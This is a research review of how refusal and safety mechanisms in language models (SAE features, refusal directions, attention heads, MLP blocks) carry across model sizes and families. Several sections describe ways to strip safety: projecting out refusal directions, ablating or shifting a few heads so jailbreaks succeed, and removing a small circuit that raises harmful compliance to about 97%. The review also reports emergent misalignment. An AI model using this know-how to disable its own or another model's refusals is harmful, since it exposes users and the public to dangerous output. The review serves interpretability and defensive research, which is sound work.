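Training SAEs for large models takes a lot of compute, so it would help if developers could reuse them after each round of safety training. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, trained SAEs on the base versions of six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and applied them to the chat versions. The SAEs reconstructed the chat models' activations only 7 to 9% worse, with almost no loss for the Qwen models. Galichin and colleagues suggest that this is because Qwen's base models were already trained on a lot of conversation.

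One might explain this by saying that training barely changes the activations. The researchers tested this by selecting tokens on which the base and chat activations differed substantially, with a cosine similarity below 0.9. To compare the active features, they used

overlap = (features active in both models) / (features active in either model)

Overlap here is the number of active features the two models share, divided by the number active in either model. If each model has 100 active features and they share 40, the overlap is 40/160, or 0.25. The measured overlaps ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, but the SAE still reconstructed the chat activations well. Galichin and colleagues conclude that chat training mostly changes when existing features are active, which they call feature drift.

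They then looked at refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They selected the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful prompts in the chat model and combined their directions to approximate the refusal direction. The approximation had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the original direction, but projecting it out reduced the share of safe replies from 100% to about 10%, as much as projecting out the original did. Using 64 features selected in the same way from the base model left about 70% of replies safe. Only five features were in both sets.

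This helps explain why researchers sometimes fail to find a refusal feature in an SAE trained on ordinary text. The best single feature had a cosine similarity of just 0.10 with the refusal direction, so the SAE did not isolate refusal in a single feature. Researchers could still control refusal in this model by combining 32 or more features to approximate that direction.

The refusal experiment used only a 2-billion-parameter model. The reconstruction results cover a wider range, but they can't show whether reuse would work equally well in a 70-billion-parameter model, especially one with heavier post-training.

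### Safety training that starts from SAE features

Features could also be useful for training a model. In ordinary low-rank finetuning, developers leave the original weights alone and learn a small change

ΔW = BA

where W is a d by d weight matrix, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. The number r is the rank. The columns of B determine the directions in which the change can move the layer's output. Training normally has to find useful columns without any guidance about safety.

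*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses the starting columns with an SAE. Its method, SAILS, finds the features whose activity differs most between safe and unsafe replies and condenses their directions into about 16 perpendicular ones. Training starts from these directions and can adjust them. The table shows the share of replies that a judge model rated safe.

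| Model | Ordinary low-rank training | Training all weights | SAILS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 87.6% | 89.2% | 96.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.4% | 92.2% | 99.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.0% | 92.8% | 99.2% |

Whether the benefit grows with model size depends on the measure. Compared with ordinary low-rank training, SAILS added 9.2 points in the 2B Gemma model and 7.2 in the 9B model. But it cut the share of unsafe replies about 4-fold at 2B and 19-fold at 9B. The 9B model gave so few unsafe replies after SAILS that a small change in the judge's decisions could change the 19-fold figure a lot.

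Wang, Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that SAEs are better at finding the right subspace. If r independent features matter for safety, a single difference in means recovers the subspace with an error of

√(r − 1)

however much data the researchers collect. For 16 features the error is about 3.9, while the error from a good enough SAE can be as small as they like. The first half of this is true almost by definition, because one vector can't span 16 dimensions. As the researchers acknowledge, the formula doesn't apply to methods that extract several directions from ordinary activations. Their main comparison has no version of SAILS that starts from 16 such directions, which would be the closest equivalent of the matched baselines in the Gemma experiments.

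Some of the safe replies were also weak refusals. One SAILS model answered a request for help with drug smuggling by asking, "Who is your favorite superhero?" The paper treats changing the subject as one form of refusal. The SAILS models scored similarly to or better than models given ordinary low-rank training on standard ability tests, so SAILS probably didn't damage them badly. Still, a separate check for coherence would make the safety rates more convincing.

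### Persona features in open models

Work on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that training on bad examples in a narrow domain can cause, gives the best sign that similar safety-related features exist in models of very different sizes. OpenAI researchers traced this misbehavior in GPT-4o to a few "misaligned persona" features, representing traits such as toxicity and sarcasm. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025), a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, then looked for similar features in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

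The researchers trained both models on bad medical advice and identified the 200 SAE features that the training strengthened most. These included a feature for jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play an evil character, and others for sarcasm, fictional villains and psychological manipulation. The researchers then switched off ten relevant features in a single layer of each model. Misaligned replies became much rarer but didn't disappear, and the text stayed coherent.

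The choice of features was fairly stable across training runs. Across finetuning runs with three random seeds, 145 of the 200 most strengthened features in Llama and 158 in Qwen appeared in every run. Training on good medical advice also strengthened many of the misalignment features, though by less, so an auditor who treated any increase as a warning would raise false alarms.

These results suggest that persona features are a useful unit in both small and large models. They don't show that ten features account for the same share of the behavior in each, because the researchers chose the number ten. The SAEs also differed greatly. The one for GPT-4o had 2.1 million features, compared with about 131,000 in each of those for the open models, and was trained on 200 times as much data.

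### Why feature counts are hard to compare

A model has a fixed number of neurons, but researchers choose how many features an SAE has. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a large enough SAE would settle on one correct list of features. It compared SAEs of different sizes trained on the same model, mainly GPT-2 Small, by moving features from larger ones into smaller ones.

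Some features from the larger SAEs improved the smaller SAEs' reconstructions, so they captured information the smaller SAEs had missed. Other features mostly repeated what the smaller SAEs already contained. Part of this repetition comes from feature splitting, in which one general feature in a small SAE becomes several specific ones in a larger SAE. For example, a feature for base64 text split into three, including one for letters and one for digits.

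A larger SAE can also merge several simple features into one. Suppose a model represents three colors and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE might learn nine, one for each combination, and use only one at a time. SAE training rewards having few active features, so it favors the nine combined features even though the model represents only six colors and shapes. In real SAEs, Leask and colleagues found that a feature for Einstein could be broken down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

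If safety features split into narrower ones in a larger dictionary, refusal could look more spread out even though the model had not changed. Switching off the top ten features would also remove less of the refusal behavior. Researchers often use larger dictionaries for larger models, so this is easy to mistake for an effect of model size.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) has this problem in its count of features that specialize in attention queries. By one threshold, 53.8% of the features in a Gemma 2 model qualified, compared with 9.75% in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama dictionary was twice as large, 32,768 features against 16,384. If both models had the same number of qualifying features, doubling the dictionary would have lowered the share to about 27%, so dictionary size alone can't explain the gap. Splitting could explain some of the rest, because each part of a split feature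 gets a lower score than the whole would, but the models may also really differ.

The number of features active at once also matters. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) cataloged 1,758 features related to pornography, politics, violence and terrorism in Qwen2.5-3B. They first trained several SAEs with the same dictionary size on the MLP output of one layer and counted the safety features in each.

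| Features active at once | Rise in the model's loss | Safety features found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.124 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.069 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.048 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.002 | 0 |

The number of identifiable safety features ranges from zero to 1,160 across SAEs for a single layer of one model. The SAE that best preserved the model's predictions had none, so accurate reconstruction is a poor guide to choosing an SAE for safety work. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mostly correlational, with only a few small steering experiments.

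Larger dictionaries don't reliably work better, either. With SAILS, 96.8% of Gemma 2 2B's replies were safe when the dictionary had about 16,000 features, and 94.6% were safe when it had about 65,000. Wang, Ma and colleagues think feature splitting may explain the drop. In the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, about 65% of the 34 million features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so a dictionary can have far fewer working features than its size suggests. Neurons avoid these problems, and Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of neurons are about as small as circuits made of SAE features.

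Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, which is sensible for work on a single model. To compare models of different sizes, researchers would need to report results with several dictionary sizes for each model, because the trend could depend on whether the number of features stays constant or grows in proportion to the stream's width.

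Suitable SAEs are only starting to appear. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained them for three sizes of Qwen3 and report that selected features can steer the models toward refusal. The SAEs cover every layer of the 1.7B and 4B models but only the first nine of the 8B model's 36 layers. Wang, Ma and colleagues found that safe and unsafe replies separate most clearly well past the middle of Gemma 2 2B, so the 8B layers without SAEs may matter most for safety.

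## Whether refusal stays in the same heads and layers

If refusal depended on the same heads and layers in every model, developers could save a lot of work by finding them in a small model, then monitoring or protecting the matching ones in a large model. A head in one model has no exact counterpart in another, so researchers compare how many heads matter for refusal, what share of all heads they make up and how deep in the network they are. The results depend heavily on how each study decides which heads matter.

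### How researchers score a head

The direct test is removal: set a head's output to zero and see whether the model still refuses. Testing every combination of heads this way is impossible, so most studies rank the heads with a cheaper score and then remove the ones at the top. The usual score measures how much a head writes along a refusal direction:

s = o · r̂

where o is the vector that the head adds to the residual stream and r̂ is the refusal direction, rescaled to length 1.

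Small differences in how the score is defined can change the ranking of heads completely. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* uses the absolute value of s on harmful prompts. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the head's output on a matched prompt that the model should answer. The following example applies both scores to three imaginary heads.

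| Head | s on a harmful prompt | s on a harmless prompt | Absolute value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C | −4 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

Ranking the heads by absolute value puts head A first and head B last, while ranking them by the difference puts B first. Head A writes the same amount whatever the prompt, so it can't help the model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Head C pushes against refusal, but the absolute value makes it look like a safety head.

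Both scores also count only what a head writes along the direction itself. A head in an early layer might matter because later layers turn its output into a refusal signal, and these scores would miss that.

### A few dozen heads out of a thousand

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen and Qwen2. For each of 50 harmful prompts, the researchers ranked all the attention heads and removed the top ones. Qwen2 has 784 heads and the other models have 1,024 each, and removing a few dozen made harmful answers much more common. In Llama 2, a handful of heads ranked near the top for every prompt. The important heads were mostly in the middle and upper layers, whereas earlier work had found safety heads mainly in early layers.

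The researchers ranked the heads separately for each prompt, so the set they removed could differ between prompts. The total number of heads involved in refusal across all 50 prompts is therefore probably larger than the number removed for any one prompt.

Removing around 200 heads also damaged the models, making their replies very short or incoherent. In Qwen, the share of replies beginning "I'm sorry, but I'm not sure what you mean by" rose from 4% with 100 heads removed to 46% with 200. A safety classifier would probably rate such replies as harmless, so a damaged model could look like one that had started refusing again.

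The researchers then tried to spread safety over more heads. They trained the models on refusals of 256 harmful instructions and randomly switched off half the heads at each step, so the models couldn't rely on any small group. They kept all heads on for ordinary examples. After this training, removing the top-ranked heads raised the rate of harmful answers much more slowly.

The models also resisted jailbreaks better. Across four automated attacks, the share of harmful replies fell from 74–100% to at most 1.3% in Llama 3, and from 75–100% to 0.7–21% in Qwen2. MMLU scores fell by at most 1.2 percentage points, and the models refused harmless requests about as often as before. These comparisons are with the original models, so some of the improvement may come from the extra safety examples rather than from switching heads off.

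Even so, training changed how concentrated safety was in models whose size stayed the same.

### Heads that work against refusal

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, found attention heads that make refusal less likely in reasoning models that often give harmful answers. They trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse, and applied it at each token of the chain of thought. In the less safe models, the predicted chance of refusal rose as the model reasoned and stayed high, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, where a fixed marker closes the reasoning. Safer models, such as Qwen3-Thinking and Phi-4-Reasoning, showed little or no drop.

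To find the cause of the drop, the researchers applied the probe to the contribution of one head at a time at the point where the drop occurred. A small share of heads, scattered through the deeper layers, strongly suppressed refusal. Silencing the 3% that suppressed it most brought the share of harmful answers below 10% in poorly aligned models. Two of the models in the study, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, originally gave harmful answers to 19% to 38% of requests, depending on the model and the test set.

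The probe may have made late heads look more important than they are. Yin, Leong and colleagues trained it on activations from the last layer but used it to score heads from every layer, and an early head's output may change a lot before it reaches the last layer. They also warn that other parts of the model can compensate for removed heads, and that removing too many heads makes the generated text collapse.

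The paper describes further training as a more practical fix. Training on only the 700 examples with the largest drops, from a collection of about 40,000, reduced harmful answers to between 3% and 6%. Training can largely correct the problem without changing model size. The high scores during reasoning also suggest that these models recognize harmful requests before answering.

### Why removing heads can have no effect

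By contrast, *Attention Is Where You Attack* (Srivastava and Panda, 2026) found that removing up to 20 top-ranked heads from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters changed at most one of each model's 39 to 50 refusals.

The choice of score helps explain the conflict. Srivastava and Panda ranked heads by how strongly they attend to the system prompt, which contains the safety instructions. This score can rank a head highly even if it writes little along the refusal direction, and it can miss heads that write strongly along that direction using information from the user's request.

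Redundancy, including compensation by other heads for those removed, could also produce both results. If a model keeps refusing until 30 heads are removed, a study that removes 20 will find no effect, while one that removes 50 will find a sharp drop in refusals.

Ranking heads one at a time can mislead if some of them back one another up. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) instead give every head and neuron an on/off switch and optimize all the switches together, while penalizing large sets. They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and found a set containing 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons. Removing it raised compliance with harmful requests from 0.8% to 96.9%, while the model kept 92.1% of its general ability. In a model with 1,024 heads, 3.03% is 31 heads, about as many as in the studies that rank heads individually.

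The researchers removed the neurons along with the heads, so we can't tell from this result how much the heads do on their own. The result still has a defensive use, because the model kept 96.5% of its safety when Yu and colleagues left the same parts unchanged during further training for helpfulness.

### Where the top heads sit in Llama, Qwen and Gemma

The important heads can be in different places in different model families, even when the models are about the same size. Son and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B on two kinds of refusal. A model gives a knowledge-based refusal when it can't know the answer, for instance because the question is about something invented, and a safety-based refusal when answering would cause harm or violate someone's privacy.

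The researchers wrote 213 sets of four prompts, with each set sharing a topic and format. Each set has one prompt for knowledge refusal, one for safety refusal, and a similar answerable prompt for each. They also trained each model further, first on knowledge refusal and then on safety refusal, and ran the head tests on these retrained versions.

Safety-based and knowledge-based refusals had similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they matched best, but they weren't interchangeable. A probe trained on safety-based refusals correctly classified 80 to 86% of the knowledge prompts, while one trained on knowledge-based refusals correctly classified only 58 to 63% of the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the differences between the two kinds appeared in the last layers. Son and colleagues conclude that refusal is determined first and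 the reason for it is specified later.

In Llama and Qwen, the five heads that wrote most strongly along the direction shared by both kinds of refusal were concentrated in the last fifth of the network. In Gemma, the top five were scattered between 12% and 60% of the way through. In all three models, removing the top five heads weakened the shared direction more than removing random heads did.

Five heads are a small sample, and the researchers measured how removing heads affected the direction, not how often the models refused. Still, the families differ greatly here at similar model sizes. If someone compared a small Llama model with a large Gemma model and found the top heads in earlier layers of the Gemma model, size would be a poor explanation.

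### Heads that keep signaling harm, at 8B and 70B

The best evidence on size comes from *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026), which studies what happens inside a model when a jailbreak succeeds and compares the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. To score attention heads, the researchers trace the refusal direction backward from a middle layer through the weights of earlier attention layers, finding what each head would have to output to strengthen it. This gives early heads some credit for indirect effects, but the tracing leaves out the MLP blocks.

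They then compared each head's score on harmless requests, on harmful requests that the model refused, and on successful jailbreak versions of those harmful requests. In the first 13 layers of the 8B model, which have 416 heads, jailbreaks weakened 21 heads and strengthened 17. Another 80 heads responded to harmful requests and changed little under attack, so a signal that the request was harmful remained in the model even while it answered. The weakening came mainly from the words the jailbreak added, not from the harmful request inside it.

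The researchers tested whether this weakening could cause a jailbreak to succeed by imitating it on plainly worded harmful requests, shifting the output of the affected heads against refusal. In the 8B model, shifting eight affected heads raised compliance from about zero to 95%, while shifting 21 random heads raised it to only 4%. Like forcing a single neuron, this shows that these heads can control refusal, but not that they normally produce most of it.

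| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 80 |
| Heads, all layers | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| Layer of the refusal direction | 12 | 26 |
| Heads that jailbreaks weaken | 21, mostly in layers 0–3 | 62, in layers 0–6 |
| Heads that jailbreaks strengthen | 17, in layers 5–12 | 83, in layers 8–20 |
| Heads shifted to reach about 95% compliance | 8 | about 40 |
| The same number as a share of all heads | 0.8% | 0.8% |

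The number of heads needed grew fivefold, as did the total number of heads, so the share needed stayed the same. Refusal is still spread over more heads in the 70B model, and a developer protecting individual heads would have more of them to protect. Shifting eight heads in the 70B model raised compliance only from about 6% to 7%, so a researcher who tested the same number of heads in both models might wrongly conclude that heads no longer matter in the larger one.

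Yin, Han and Li call the 70B results preliminary. Of roughly 10,000 attempted jailbreaks, only 40 met their criteria in the 70B model, compared with 176 in the 8B model. They tested the shifts on 50 requests and used the same strength setting in both models, which might disturb the heads by different amounts relative to the heads' normal activity.

They built a detector by averaging signals of this kind from the components that best separate harmful requests from harmless ones. It needs no model training, only labeled examples to choose the components and set a threshold. On Llama-3-8B, the detector reached an F1 score of 0.888 across ten test sets, slightly better than the 0.880 of WildGuard, a dedicated safety classifier. F1 accounts for both missed detections and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

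In Gemma 2, the signal's score fell from 0.853 at 2 billion parameters to 0.816 at 9 billion and 0.798 at 27 billion. In Qwen, it fell slightly, from 0.860 at 7 billion to 0.847 at 14 billion. The signal was still useful in the larger models, since using Gemma's own refusals as the detector scored only 0.47 to 0.52. The number of components that worked best showed no trend with size (115, 577 and 38 in the three Gemma models), so it is a poor measure of how widely safety is spread.

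### Moving safety weights from one model to another

Heads are only part of each layer. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) tested the other parts by copying weights from a safety-trained model into one with the same architecture but without that safety training. If the second model starts to refuse, the copied weights must contain some of the changes that safety training made.

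The study used two pairs of models. Both models in the first pair have 7 billion parameters, 28 layers and a Qwen design, and both in the second have 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a Llama design. The study kept only harmful prompts that the safety-trained model in a pair refused and the other model answered, 30 from each of three collections.

| Weights copied | Refusals in the Qwen pair (three collections) | Refusals in the Llama pair (three collections) |
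|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 5, 2 and 10 of 30 | 5, 0 and 0 of 30 |
| All MLP weights | 19, 17 and 27 of 30 | 21, 4 and 17 of 30 |

In a larger test on the Qwen pair, with 100 prompts, copying the MLP weights produced 61 refusals and copying the attention weights produced 8. This does not necessarily contradict the studies of heads, because copying weights and removing heads test different things. Heads could carry a refusal signal that the MLP blocks compute, in which case removing the heads would stop refusal even if safety training had mostly changed the MLP weights. These models also have several times as many MLP weights as attention weights, so copying all the MLP weights would probably transfer more behavior even if safety training had changed both kinds equally.

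In the 100-prompt test, the model that received the MLP weights also refused 33 of 100 harmless requests, compared with 2 for the model that received the attention weights.

Zong and colleagues then divided the MLP weights into blocks of four layers and searched for the best blocks to copy, adding one at a time. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, which covered both pairs and all three collections. But refusal counts did not settle which block came first for one collection. No single block produced any refusals in the Llama pair, and five blocks tied in the Qwen pair, so the researchers chose the block that gave more safe answers of other kinds. The margin was also small in the 100-prompt test, where layers 8 to 11 produced 13 refusals and layers 20 to 23 produced 11.

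Copying half of a model at a time, with both attention and MLP weights, gives less consistent results. In the 100-prompt test on the Qwen pair, copying the second half produced 44 refusals and copying the first half produced 24, although layers 8 to 11 are in the first half. In the Llama pair, copying the first half produced 18, 2 and 10 refusals on the three collections, and copying the second half produced 0, 2 and 0. These results suggest that much of the Qwen pair's transferable refusal is in later layers, and that the two pairs are less alike than they appeared in the block searches.

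A block's effect also depends on which others are copied with it. In five of the six searches, adding another safety-trained block reduced refusals at some point. With 100 prompts, copying six of the seven blocks produced 64 refusals of harmful requests and 23 of innocent ones, while copying all seven produced 61 and 33. A single layer or block may therefore be too small a unit of analysis.

### Whether safety training changes earlier layers

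*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compared safety training in Gemma 3 1B, a model with 26 layers, with training on mathematics, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and calling software tools. Chopra used SAEs trained on the model before this fine-tuning, so the features stayed the same and only their activity could change.

| Training task | Changed features examined at layer 7 | Changed features examined at layer 22 |
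|---|---|---|
| Safety | 30 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 10 | 20 |
| Sentence logic | 10 | 10 |
| Tool calling | 10 | 50 |

Safety is the only task with more changed features in the early layer (30) than in the later one (10), and Chopra concludes that safety training concentrates its changes earlier than other training does. But these counts don't include every feature that changed. Chopra identified the main directions in which training had moved the activations, flagged those that switched unusually many features on or off, and examined ten features for each flagged direction. The safety counts therefore reflect three flagged directions in the early layer and one in the later layer.

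A broader measure in the same study doesn't support the conclusion. Chopra compared all the feature activities before and after training using cosine similarity, where 1 means no change in their relative strengths. The similarity was 0.898 at layer 7 and 0.707 at layer 22 for safety training, and 0.894 and 0.708 for mathematics training. By this measure, safety training changed the late layer more than the early one, and it changed each layer about as much as mathematics training did.

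The result also comes from one small model, with 1 billion parameters. Even if safety training does affect that model's early layers in an unusual way, this wouldn't show where the changes occur in a larger model.

### Converting layer numbers to relative depth

Layer 12 is more than a third of the way through a 32-layer model but near the start of an 80-layer one. Researchers often correct for this with relative depth:

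relative depth = l / (L − 1)

where l is the layer's number, counting from 0, and L is the number of layers. The first layer has a relative depth of 0 and the last has a relative depth of 1. In Llama-3-8B, the refusal direction that Yin, Han and Li used came from layer 12, which gives 12/31, or 0.39. In the 70B model it came from layer 26, which gives 26/79, or 0.33. The layer number more than doubled, while the relative depth fell slightly.

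The block that Zong and colleagues found, layers 8 to 11, is at a relative depth of 0.30 to 0.41 in the Qwen pair and 0.26 to 0.35 in the Llama pair. The models have such similar numbers of layers that the results can't show whether refusal stays at the same layer number or the same relative depth. An 80-layer model would make this easy to tell, because the block would still be layers 8 to 11 if the layer number stays fixed, but roughly layers 20 to 28 if the relative depth from the Llama pair stays fixed.

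In Llama 3, the heads that jailbreaks strengthen don't stay at exactly the same layer numbers or the same relative depth as the model gets larger. Yin, Han and Li found them in layers 5 to 12 of the 8B model and layers 8 to 20 of the 70B model. The same relative depth in the 70B model would be about layers 13 to 31. The upper end of the 8B range is unreliable because their analysis of that model stopped at layer 12, so they would have missed any such heads in later layers. The lower end doesn't have this problem, and it moved from layer 5 to layer 8, which is later by number but earlier by relative depth.

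One possible explanation is that recognizing a harmful request takes a few more layers in the larger model, while most of the additional layers are used for other things. Measured by relative depth, the process would then appear to happen earlier. Reporting both the layer number and the relative depth avoids this problem.

### Which studies compare sizes

Most of this evidence compares families or studies a single model.

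| Source | Models in the main tests of heads or layers | Compares sizes within a family? |
|---|---|---|
| *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* | Four Llama and Qwen models, 7B to 8B | No |
| Yin, Leong and colleagues | Reasoning models from several developers | No |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B | No |
| Son and colleagues | Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, 7B to 9B | No |
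| Yin, Han and Li | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B | Yes, for Llama 3 |
| Zong and colleagues | One 7B pair and one 8B pair | No |
| Chopra | Gemma 3 1B | No |

The two Llama 3 models differ in both width and number of layers, so the only comparison of sizes can't show which difference changed where the important heads are. Comparing Qwen3-0.6B with Qwen3-1.7B would help because they have the same number of layers and heads. If the important heads were at different depths in those two models, the number of layers couldn't be the reason.

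## Whether findings transfer between sizes and families

Papers often call a finding general because it holds in many models, but that can mean three different things.

| What transfers | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The method | The same search succeeds again, with a new answer in each model | Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in each of 13 models |
| The structure | The answers look alike | Shifting about 0.8% of heads overrode refusal in both Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B |
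| The object | A particular vector, neuron or feature from one model works in another | A refusal vector from a 2B model steers a 9B one |

Sharkey and colleagues make a similar distinction between methods and conclusions. They point out that interpretability researchers have concentrated so heavily on transformers that they rarely separate general findings from model-specific ones.

Most claims of generality in safety research are claims that a method works on many models. In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) edited models' weights so that each layer writes slightly more along the refusal direction. All nine chat models in their main test, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, then refused harmful requests more often. But the researchers estimated a separate direction for each model, just as Kazemi and colleagues searched for a separate neuron in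 each of theirs. The nine directions could therefore have nothing in common beyond their effect.

### A map between two sizes of Gemma

Directions are the easiest units to carry between models, because a linear map turns any direction in one activation space into a direction in another. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose that models with the same tokenizer and training data are related by an affine map

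h_T ≈ A h_S + p

where h_S is the source model's activation on some text, h_T is the target model's activation on the same text, A is a matrix and p is a constant offset. From Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B, A has 3,584 rows and 2,304 columns, or about 8.3 million numbers. The researchers ran both models on ten million tokens and adjusted A and p to minimize

average of ‖A h_S + p − h_T‖

For the chat versions, a third of the text came from conversations. The fit uses no labels for harmful or harmless text.

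To test refusal, Bello and colleagues estimated a steering vector from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. They report that a vector carried between the two models weakened refusal as much as one estimated in the target model. But they used only 15 replies at each steering strength. If half the replies are harmless, the standard error is about 13 percentage points, so the test could have missed a noticeable difference between the two vectors. They also steered the 9B model on 13 multiple-choice tests of traits such as narcissism and openness. Average correlations between the effects of the carried vectors and those of the 9B model's own vectors ranged from 0.73 to 0.98.

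Bello and colleagues recommend pairing layers at similar relative depths, but the layers didn't have to match closely. Their maps connect layer 20 of the 2B model, which is 80% of the way through, with layer 20 of the 9B model, which is 49% of the way through.

A map from a narrow model to a wide one also can't reach all of the wide model's dimensions. It can reach at most 2,304 of the 9B model's 3,584, so it would miss any part of refusal that the larger model handles in the other 1,280.

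### Refusal directions across 110 pairs of models

Bello and colleagues left open whether transfer would survive a much larger gap in size or a change of family. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested both with 11 chat models from five families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters. They fitted a map for each of the 110 ordered pairs, carried the source's refusal direction through it, and measured

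recovery = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_native − E₀)

E is the share of harmless requests that the target refuses with the carried direction added, with the target's own direction added, or with no steering (E₀). If the target's own direction raises refusals from 0 to 80% and the carried direction raises them from 0 to 40%, recovery is 50%.

| Text used to fit the map | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| School mathematics problems only | 2% |
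| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% |
| The ordinary questions plus 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts | 102% |

Random source directions had almost no effect when carried through the map for ordinary questions. When the map included harmful and harmless prompts, neither model family nor the difference in size mattered much. The direction from Llama-3.2-1B worked 101% as well in Llama-3.1-70B as that model's own, and the 70B model's direction worked 96% as well in the 1B model. This is the best evidence so far that a safety-related object can transfer across a large change in scale.

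Armstrong and colleagues explain the differences between maps by coverage, which is roughly

c = (length of the part of the direction that the map's data covers) / (length of the whole direction)

Suppose the direction is (3, 4), but the texts used to fit the map vary only along the first coordinate. The covered part is (3, 0), so c is 3/5, and the map is fitted without any information about the second coordinate. Across more than 16,000 runs on refusal, sentiment and answer correctness, recovery rose with coverage.

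Poor coverage might explain some earlier failures to transfer. Armstrong and colleagues cite one study in which a misalignment direction transferred across four model families changed behavior about as much as random directions did.

The settings for using a direction transfer less well. Armstrong and colleagues applied directions halfway through the network in the other models, but Qwen2.5-72B's own refusal direction worked only when applied three-quarters of the way through. The strength needed, relative to the usual size of the activations, varied eightfold between models.

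Recovery also doesn't measure whether one direction is enough in a large model. A direction transferred from another model scores 100% if it works as well as the target's own direction, even when both work poorly.

### Exchanging vectors without a map

Abu Shairah and colleagues took a vector from one model and used it in another without fitting a map between them. They could do this with Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B because the two models' residual streams have the same width. The table gives compliance rates on three collections of harmful or jailbreak prompts.

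| Model | Vector injected | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | None | 81.2% | 7.2% | 32.3% |
| 14B | Its own | 43.9% | 1.6% | 5.0% |
| 14B | From the 32B model | 34.5% | 0.9% | 5.0% |
| 32B | None | 83.3% | 18.4% | 42.0% |
| 32B | Its own | 72.6% | 12.2% | 21.7% |
| 32B | From the 14B model | 76.9% | 12.5% | 28.7% |

The 32B model's vector worked better on the 14B model than the 14B model's own vector did on five of six tests, and equally well on the sixth. Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that the 32B model may have learned a more distinct representation of safety. The 14B model's vector also helped the 32B model, but less than the 32B model's own vector did.

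It is surprising that this worked at all, because coordinates in the residual stream have no fixed meaning. The same list of 5,120 numbers could represent refusal in one model and something unrelated in the other. Two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.01. The two Qwen models' coordinates might be partly aligned, perhaps because of how Qwen trained them.

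The exchange had no random vector for comparison, so some of the benefit could come from the edit itself rather than the particular vector. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the benefit, since the 14B model's MMLU score fell by only 0.3 points with the borrowed vector. But the researchers didn't report whether the borrowed vectors made the models refuse more harmless requests.

### Different rules for probes and steering directions

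A direction that detects a property and one that changes it need different rules when they move between models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted one map M_AB from model A to model B and another map M_BA back again. Their rules are

steering direction in B = M_AB δ

probe in B = M_BAᵀ w

where δ is the steering direction in A, w is the probe in A, and ᵀ means the transpose, which swaps a matrix's rows and columns.

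The steering rule has no offset because a steering direction is a difference between two activations, and the offset added to both cancels in the subtraction. Bello and colleagues' formula for transferring a vector keeps the offset, which adds the same vector to every direction they transfer. The probe rule translates in the opposite direction, from B's activation into A's coordinates, and applies A's probe there.

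Suppose B stores A's first coordinate at twice the size and its second at half the size, so that (3, 1) in A becomes (6, 0.5) in B. The probe (1, 1) gives a score of 4 in A. The probe rule turns it into (0.5, 2), which also gives 4 in B. The steering rule would turn it into (2, 0.5), which gives 12.25. But (2, 0.5) is the right steering direction, because adding (1, 1) in A corresponds to adding (2, 0.5) in B.

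Sadeghi and Becker tested both rules on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B, using truthfulness and sentiment as the properties. They tested transfer in both directions between each pair of models, which gave 12 cases across the two properties. A transferred probe kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. A transferred steering direction kept 44 to 93% of the effect of the target model's own direction, and did worse than the probe in 11 of the 12 cases.

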